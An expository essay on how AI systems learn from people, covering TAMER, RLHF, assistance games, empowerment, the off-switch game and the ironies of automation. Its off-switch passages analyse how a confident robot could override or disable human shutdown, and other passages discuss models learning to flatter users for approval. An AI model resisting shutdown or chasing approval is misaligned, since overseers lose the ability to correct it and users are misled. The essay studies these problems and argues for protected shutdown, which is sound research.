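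With Crayons, the designer paints a few strokes of one colour over a hand and a few of another over the background. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels, applies it to the whole image, and shows the result as a see-through layer over the image. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first attempt labels too much of the hand as background. The designer paints over some of the missed skin, and the second attempt finds most of the hand but also labels parts of the background as skin. A few more strokes correct most of these errors.

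Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds of each correction, even with 200,000 painted pixels, each with 150 measurements. They used a decision tree, which sorts pixels by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the area around a pixel is redder than some threshold. Finding the best threshold for every question took too long, so Crayons searched only the middle 20% of the values. This made each tree a weaker learner, but designers reached a good classifier sooner because they could correct it more often.

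Suppose a careful algorithm removes 90% of the remaining errors in each ten-minute round, while a quick one removes half in each 20-second round. After ten minutes, the careful algorithm leaves a tenth of the original errors. The quick one leaves less than a thousandth after ten rounds, which take under four minutes. Real errors get harder to remove as they become rarer, so the quick algorithm's real advantage is smaller. But quick feedback also shows people where to paint next, which saves them from labelling pixels that the classifier already gets right.

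Fails and Olsen gave five people four problems and timed how long they took to reach 98% agreement with images the researchers had labelled by hand. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. People who painted a little and then looked at the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot first.

The test was easier than it sounds. It scored each classifier on the training images, so it did not measure how well the classifier would work in a new room. A laser spot is also so small that a classifier could probably have passed by labelling all 76,800 pixels of an image as background.

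### Teaching by approval in TAMER

A person using Crayons must know the right answer for each pixel they paint. In a game, people can often tell that a move was bad without knowing the best one. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method for such cases called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict how much approval each possible action would get, and takes the one it predicts would get the most.

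After each key press, the agent compares the feedback with its prediction and corrects part of the error. If it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and in the simplest case correcting a tenth of it raises the prediction to 0.28. The agent does not update its prediction when the trainer presses no key, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets its rewards from a reward function, usually one that a programmer has written, and tries to maximise their total over the future:

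r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The hard part is working out which actions earned which rewards. In Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks into complete rows, a badly placed block may leave a gap that does no visible harm until twenty blocks later. The agent may need hundreds of games to learn which placement was at fault, but a trainer can see the gap at once and disapprove. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer's judgment already allows for long-term effects, so a TAMER agent does not add up future approval.

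Human feedback still arrives slightly late. Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers respond between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action they are judging, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a trainer presses a key at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

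Nine people trained Tetris agents. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the real experiment. The table compares the results with those other researchers had reported for agents that learned without a trainer.

| Method | Lines cleared per game by game 3 | Lines cleared per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
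| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the others, but the best of the others eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The genetic algorithm is the better choice for Tetris, where a few thousand practice games do little harm. The first three attempts matter much more for a car on a public road, where bad attempts can injure people. Knox and Stone suggested relying on a trainer at first and on a programmed reward later.

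### How people teach

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) collects studies of how people behave when they teach such systems, including evidence that they give more praise than blame. This causes trouble for an agent that tries to maximise its total future approval. Suppose a person is teaching a simulated frog to reach water and approves of most of its steps. Reaching the water ends the game and therefore the praise, so the frog collects more approval by staying away. TAMER avoids this problem because it considers only immediate approval. Knox and Stone later found a way for agents to value long-term approval without this problem, and these agents coped better with unfamiliar situations.

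People also use feedback to communicate things designers did not intend. When Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to train a simulated agent to bake a cake, some gave positive feedback to an empty bowl that the agent had not touched. They were guiding it to pick up the bowl next, although the researchers had told them that they could not direct its actions. The agent learned significantly better once the researchers changed it to accept such guidance.

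People do not always welcome a system's questions, though another common assumption was that they would answer all of them. An algorithm can learn from fewer examples by asking about the ones it is least sure of. But when Maya Cakmak and colleagues had a robot do this, people found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. A robot that asked only some of the time learned just as fast. People liked it best when the robot waited for them to say "do you have any questions?" Horvitz tried to solve the same problem of when to interrupt people with LookOut, but here the person's answer is also training data.

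Teaching a system can also change the person who teaches it. A professional cellist training a program to recognise her bowing discovered that she bowed less precisely than she had thought. Students using the same program learned to give clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could do. This makes interactive systems hard to test, because the quality of the result depends partly on the person and how much they have practised.

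### Machine teaching

People who teach a system often want to explain their corrections as well as make them. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017), from Microsoft Research, proposed a discipline for this. It distinguished machine teaching research, which makes the teacher more productive, from machine learning research, which improves the learning algorithm. The discipline was meant for teachers who know a subject but not machine learning, such as a paralegal with hundreds of thousands of briefs to sort.

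A teacher's idea of a category often changes during the work. Suppose someone has labelled 1,000 web pages as "gardening" and then decides that the 100 about botanical gardens do not belong. She now has to find and relabel all 100. If she had given botanical gardens a subcategory of their own, she could have moved the whole group with one change. The extra labels would not have helped the algorithm, but they would have saved her time and recorded her decision for colleagues.

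Subcategories can also overcome the limits of a simple algorithm. An algorithm that only adds up weighted evidence cannot learn to find pages about either gardening or cooking but not both. If the teacher adds a category for pages about both, the algorithm can give gardening and cooking one point each and subtract two for "both", so pages about both score zero. The teacher can also search for rare cases. Someone teaching a program to recognise recipes might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes for insects, which a random sample would probably miss.

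Simard and colleagues asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write Tetris within a month. Most were confident because they knew how to break the job into parts. Machine learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a program to recognise kitchen utensils in that time.

The comparison shows what the discipline was meant to achieve, but Simard and colleagues did not test whether teachers build better models with these methods. They also excluded problems with almost unlimited labelled data, in which they included computer vision and speech. Language models have since removed some of the need for such teaching, because a user can often describe a category in a sentence. Companies now sell tools that let organisations fine-tune models on their own material.

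### Learning from comparisons

A TAMER trainer has to watch the agent as it learns. This is practical when learning takes three games of Tetris, but the neural networks that mastered Atari games in the 2010s needed hundreds or thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and a second network learned from their judgments to predict rewards for the rest.

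The person sees two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The reward predictor gives each step a reward and adds these up over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂. The model then assumes that the probability of the person preferring the first clip is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the totals are 3 and 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ about 2.7, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. Training widens the gap between the totals in proportion to the remaining 0.12 if the person prefers the first clip, and narrows it in proportion to 0.88 if they prefer the second, so the surprising answer has over seven times as much effect. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Elo ratings in chess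 similarly predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. In the example, this assumption lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84. It also stops one mistaken answer from having an enormous effect when the predictor is almost certain.

The agent meanwhile trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted reward. As its behaviour changes, people judge new clips of it, and their answers update the predictor. To choose the clips, Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and picked the pairs for which the predictions varied most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

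They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the existing scores from the agent. The robot tasks took 700 human comparisons each, and the agents nearly matched ones trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 each, and the results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. People usually answered in three to five seconds, so the experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that the human work for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

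The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. No one had to write a formula for a good backflip, which would have been difficult. The human-feedback results for both the robot tasks and the Atari games are tentative because each came from a single training run. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight robot tasks.

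When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents sometimes learned strange behaviour. In Pong, which resembles table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The predictor had never received judgments on this kind of play. Crayons users painted over new mistakes as they appeared, and training the agents likewise depended on people continuing to give feedback.

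Crayons users wanted the classifier for their own projects, but most of the feedback in this study came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a special case of the formal model behind assistance games, in which only the person knows the goal. In this special case, the person can only state preferences.

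### From users to paid raters

Comparisons suit language models because it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to define a good answer. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, using the same formula, and then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Other companies adopted the approach, which became a standard part of making a chatbot.

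This moved most of the teaching to before release. The company sets the goal in written instructions, and raters use them to judge answers they do not need themselves. A user can still correct the chatbot during a conversation, but this normally does not change the underlying model, so the next user may see the same mistake.

Companies had good reasons not to let their models learn from users during use. One model serves millions of people who want different things, and a company can inspect a fixed set of ratings before training on it. Learning from the public also exposes a system to abuse. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because users had got it to post offensive messages.

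Preference learning now also helps produce autonomous agents. As early as 2021, OpenAI used people's comparisons of answers to train WebGPT, a model that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Today's agents mostly run on language models that have had some form of preference training, usually combined with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. Preference training makes a model better at following instructions, which is useful whether it is assisting someone or working alone.

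### Learning from users after release

Several recent projects try to bring users back into training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, using people's comments on earlier answers along with their long-term conversation history. The models did better than strong alternatives when judged on how well they served individual users, and training on the comments also improved results on reasoning tasks. The researchers expected major gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they trained on a fixed collection of conversations and did not test this.

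*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from ordinary follow-up messages without ratings or a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a summary, gets two pages, and replies that they wanted three sentences. With that reply, the model will usually write a better summary. Training then makes the model more likely to give the better answer without the reply. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a cycle in which models gather experience on users' machines and a central server uses it to update them. Such systems can also get worse, and *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small language model learns from feedback during use and when it deteriorates.

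The code editor Cursor already has such a cycle in commercial use. In September 2025 the company reported that it was retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit several times a day, on records of which suggestions people accepted. In its example, an accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one lost 0.25, and silence earned nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

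0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%, which is a new form of one of Horvitz's thresholds. Cursor said the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer. This is an improvement in timing, but the figures don't show whether people finished their work faster.

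Conversation is riskier, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Suppose users prefer a flattering answer to a franker one 60% of the time. The formula for comparisons gives the flattering answer a reward that is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. A model that only maximises reward will flatter every time, even though users preferred the franker answer in 40% of comparisons. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

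In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The usual tests did not reveal the fault because users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it.

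Paid raters can prefer flattery too, but they have less reason to, because they are usually judging answers to someone else's question. Learning from follow-up messages doesn't solve the problem either. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a model that gives in and then learns from the conversation is trained to give in sooner.

Crayons avoided this difficulty because its users could see at a glance which pixels were wrong. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so their approval reflects how the answer sounds more than whether it is right. Learning from live users is therefore safest where they soon find out whether the help was good, as programmers do when they run their code.

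## Assistance games

A system that learns from people's approval may pursue the approval itself, as OpenAI's flattering model did. In theory, an assistance game avoids this problem. It is a formal model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine succeeds only if she gets what she wants, so her approval and corrections are evidence about the goal and have no value of their own.

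*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the version of assistance games that later work builds on. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. A robot that watched someone have coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot aims from the start to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

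### The elements of the game

| Element | Meaning | Example in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is in the cup |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | She can reach for a tin; it can make a drink, ask or wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Pouring usually fills the cup |
| Θ | The possible goals, of which the human knows the true one, θ | Coffee or tea |
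| R | The reward, which is the same for both players and depends on θ | 10 for the right drink |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities, which both players know | Coffee is 60% likely |
| γ | How much later rewards count, as in ordinary reinforcement learning | A drink now is better than one in an hour |

On each turn both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot may base its choices on all the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, because they would reveal the goal. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward.

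### Watching, asking and acting

Suppose the robot gives coffee a probability of 60% and tea 40%. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one −10, and asking subtracts 1. Making coffee straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, because the robot then makes the right drink for certain.

Before the robot does anything, the user reaches for the coffee tin. She does this with probability 0.9 if she wants coffee and 0.2 if she wants tea. The new probability of coffee is:

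(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.87

Making coffee is now worth 7.4, so asking is still better. A second, independent reach raises the probability to 97% and the value of making coffee to 9.4, so the robot should make it without asking. Asking and making coffee have equal value when the probability is 95%.

These thresholds are like LookOut's, but here the robot can also plan to learn more. After the first reach, it could wait to see whether she reaches again. There is an 81% chance that she will. If she does, it makes coffee, and if not, it asks. This plan has an expected reward of about 9.3, so watching is better than asking at once if the delay reduces the reward by less than 0.3. Nobody has to program the robot to be curious or polite, because watching and asking increase the shared reward.

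### Why the person gains by teaching

The person also benefits when the robot learns what she wants, so it can make sense for her to choose a slightly worse action now if it shows her preferences more clearly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

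Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she simply chose what she values most concludes that θ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

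In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much to her as 51 of each item. The robot has to know that she is choosing this way, because it changes what her action means. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a robot learns from one action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what she would have done with other goals.

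Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that uses a demonstration to learn which places on a grid are valuable. An expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. Demonstrations designed for teaching visited several good places, and the robot earned more reward after them in tests over 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Designers of such systems should therefore expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. The people who praised an empty bowl in Thomaz and Breazeal's experiment did something similar, though that agent's learning method did not handle their praise as they intended.

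### Why exact solutions do not scale

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief (the probability it gives each goal). This reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything. The problem has one hidden situation for each combination of state and goal, far fewer than in cooperative games where each player has a private history.

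The problem can still be very large. In the kitchen example, the robot's belief is a single number, and the best action changes at a couple of thresholds. With 1,000 possible goals, the belief consists of 999 numbers, and an exact solution must give the best action for every combination of them. Each action also changes what the robot will know later, so the robot has to plan over future beliefs as well as future states. Most early work used about ten goals or fewer.

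Efficient approximations also have limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a game that the same two players repeat many times, in which only the human sees a relevant fact about the world. Over time the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The average shortfall from the 63% also shrinks slowly. According to the paper's formula, cutting it to a tenth takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee, and particular tasks may be much easier.

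### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) turns building a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, into an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the plan of the house, and the players can't send messages, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the human builds and breaks. Each correct placement or break earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

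The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and estimates four things: which actions are promising, how much future reward to expect, which block belongs in each position, and what the human will do next. The program then searches through possible futures. It picks a promising action, samples a human response, estimates the reward from the predicted blocks, and repeats from the new situation. When it reaches a situation it has not searched before, it uses the network's estimate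 of the remaining reward. Training adjusts the network to match the search results and what actually happened.

If the network assigns a 70% chance that stone belongs in an empty position, placing stone there earns 0.4 on average. At 40%, placing it loses 0.2 on average. The assistant can therefore help with parts that most houses share, such as digging out the foundation, well before it can predict how the person wants to decorate.

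Training takes far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people. Programs trained only to build well were poor substitutes because they completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Programs that imitated the recordings completed about 9% because their small errors accumulated. Programs that combined imitation with search completed 26%.

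The table shows results with that last model playing the human. One rival learned to predict a builder's next action, much as an autocomplete tool does. The other started from the same predictor, then learned to imitate an experienced player acting as the assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
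| Prediction, then imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The difference is large, but the imitator learned from only nine sessions of expert assistance. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test training on preference comparisons, partly because it is hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The results therefore do not show that assistance games would beat the methods behind chatbots, which use far more data.

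Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest.

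This is evidence of augmentation, though it is based on the person's actions rather than the time taken. The game also displayed a complete, fixed plan, whereas someone designing their own house may not know what they want until they see part of it.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way, treating messages as actions. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. This would reward the assistant for looking for bugs that the user had not noticed, whereas training on user approval would not.

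### Helping without inferring a goal

A rival design does without guessing the goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase the person's ability to control her surroundings, which they measured with a quantity called empowerment. In its more recent form, this is the mutual information between the person's action a and a later state s:

I(a; s) = average of log₂ [P(s | a) / P(s)]

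Empowerment measures how much a person's choice of action reveals about what happens next. Suppose she chooses equally often among four doors that lead to different rooms. Her choice determines which of four equally likely rooms she enters, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the doors, choosing either of those leaves her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero. An assistant can therefore tell that moving the boxes helps her without knowing which room she wants.

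*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made human empowerment practical to estimate in larger environments by training networks to predict which future states follow from which actions. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, its assistant earned 91 points, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the human's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. Beating the reward-inferring assistant is a weak test, since that assistant did worse than random. The experiments also used a program in place of a human player.

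The same work proved that higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward, provided the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is not true of real goals. In the kitchen, an empowering robot might boil water and put both tins within reach but not make the coffee, because that would rule out tea. In the researchers' more serious example, an assistant should not discourage a family from having a child just because they would then have fewer choices of holiday.

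The design works best when many goals share the same first steps, as they often do in programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only what is predictable and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. They took code from a dataset and used a language model to find the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. In their study with people, the threshold was 1/16, which a continuation of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) meets if each token has a probability of about 87%.

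Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, and 78% preferred the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the new assistant. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, so each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the untrained model. The main benefit was having about 120 fewer bad suggestions to reject. Simulated programmers also solved more problems with the new assistant, but the published results for real people cover preferences and editing, not the number of problems solved.

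Empowering one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant that moved boxes for one user while a bystander pursued goals in the same space. The bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its objective did not take the bystander into account. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the power of several people and allows for their limited rationality. It also criticises assistance games for requiring each person to have a true utility function that the machine can identify.

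That criticism is fair when people's wishes are vague or changing. But aiming for empowerment means deciding which options matter and whose options matter. Empowerment is also no easier to learn from users' approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations that uses "disempowerment" in a looser sense, found that users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to disempower them.

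### When the model of the person is wrong

An assistance game gives the right answers only if the machine correctly models how goals lead to actions. Suppose the user keeps her tea behind the coffee, so she reaches towards the coffee tin 90% of the time whichever drink she wants. Her reaches are then no evidence of which drink she wants, and the probability that she wants coffee should stay at 60%. A robot with the old model still raises it to 97% after two reaches. It makes coffee because it calculates an expected value of 9.4, but the actual average is 2, and asking would have given 9.

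The robot makes a similar error if it treats repeated evidence as independent. If she reaches twice only because the lid stuck the first time, the second reach adds no new evidence. The robot's estimate should stay at 87% and it should ask, but it acts as if the estimate were 97%.

People notice such errors. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people controlled a robot with several kinds of assistance, and one method "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Eleven of them preferred a new method that also infers goals but does it better. One reply to the objection is therefore to improve the model. Laidlaw and colleagues did this using recordings of real players, and their assistants trained with unrealistically skilful simulated humans performed worst.

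Another reply is to choose a model of the user that does less harm when it is wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares literal people, who simply pursue their goal, with teachers, who act to teach the robot, and pairs them with robots that expect one or the other. A teacher paired with a robot that expects a literal person does at least as well as a literal person paired with a robot that expects a teacher. The teacher has adapted to her robot, so she does no worse with it than a literal person would, and a literal person does best with a robot that expects her to be literal. A designer who doesn't know which kind of user to expect therefore has some reason to choose the robot that expects a literal person.

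The robot can also allow for its model being wrong. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to the possibility that the user reaches for the coffee tin equally often whatever she wants. After two reaches, the probability of coffee is 91% instead of 97%, so it asks. However often she reaches, the probability never rises above 94%, which is below the 95% needed to act. This small doubt about the model prevents a lot of misplaced confidence, but the robot will sometimes ask unnecessary questions. The doubt helps only if it covers the right kind of mistake, and designers won't think of them all.

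### When the machine has learned enough

A robot that stops asking about coffee is being efficient, but the same reasoning is more worrying when the robot is deciding whether to let someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can act at once and bypass human control, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

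*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's belief by the probability p that the action is good. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and p is 80%. Acting at once has an expected value of 6. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly has an expected value of 8, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch or to press it itself. This follows from its uncertainty, so it needs no special rule about obedience.

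But the gain shrinks as the robot learns. At 99% it is only 0.1, and at certainty it is zero. People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, the gain from waiting compared with acting at once is:

10 (1 − p − e)

With an error rate of 5%, this becomes negative when p exceeds 95%, so the robot stops deferring once it calculates that it is more likely to be right than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same conflict between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors.

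They reply that deferring less is sometimes correct. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the child switch it off. If the machine's judgement is better than the person's, obeying her when she is mistaken makes her worse off. They also warn against making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

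This reply is sound if the robot's confidence is justified, but the two objections are more serious together. The robot that misread the tea drinker was 97% confident when it should have been 60%. If it made the same mistake in the off-switch game, it would override a person who is right 95% of the time. People need to be able to stop a robot that is wrongly confident, but the theory gives the robot no reason to let them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

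Keeping some doubt about the model of the person also helps here, but making the shutdown decision independent of what the robot has learned about the task gives stronger protection. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown within an assistance game as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task. The robot should neither block a shutdown nor cause one, and should otherwise work effectively. Such a machine will sometimes stop when it should have continued, so designers must still decide who may use the switch. For machines that can do serious damage, needless stops are probably acceptable, because they usually do less harm than a mistake that nobody can interrupt.

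## Robots designed for joint work with operators

An emergency stop is useful only if the person holding it can tell when to press it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long doubted that someone who mostly watches an automatic system can do this. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

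### The ironies of automation

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator still does the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After years of only watching, an expert may control the process like a beginner. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and she lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that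 time.

Suppose a plant's controls fail once a week and its five crews take turns on duty. Each crew handles about ten failures a year and mishandles 1% of them, so the plant has an accident about every two years. Engineers then improve the controls so that they fail only once a year. Each crew now handles one failure every five years. Because the crews are out of practice, they mishandle 20% of failures, so the plant has an accident every five years. Failures have fallen by 98%, but accidents have fallen by only about 60%. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

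Experiments have also shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to judge which of its decisions to reject.

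Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses.

Later experiments support much of this. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report on AI for military use, describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when all goes well but can worsen them when something fails. Periods of manual control have kept operators more engaged and helped them retain their skills. Partial automation also helps people keep track of events, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

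Human error contributes to over 80% of airline accidents, which designers can cite as a reason to remove the operator. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) reply that this figure leaves out the accidents pilots prevent. They cite a 2013 study in which pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Pilots may overstate their importance, but even if only a tiny fraction of those situations would have ended in a crash, removing pilots would cause many more accidents than it prevented.

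### From team player to design method

In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The machine and the person must agree to work together, have adequate models of each other, and be able to predict each other's behaviour. The machine must accept direction. Both must reveal their status and intentions, interpret each other's signals, negotiate goals and manage attention. The other two challenges are to approach autonomy itself collaboratively and to control the effort spent on coordination.

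These are sensible requirements, but they do not tell an engineer what to build. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, drew on them for a design method built around three properties:

- **Observability** means that each partner can see what matters about the other's status and about what the other knows of the team, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability** means that each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
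- **Directability** means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Two people carrying a sofa downstairs need observability, predictability and directability. Each has to see whether the other has a firm grip, expect a pause at the landing, and be able to say "left a bit". More is not always better, because constant commentary would distract them both. Johnson and colleagues therefore aim for just enough of each property for the partners to help each other.

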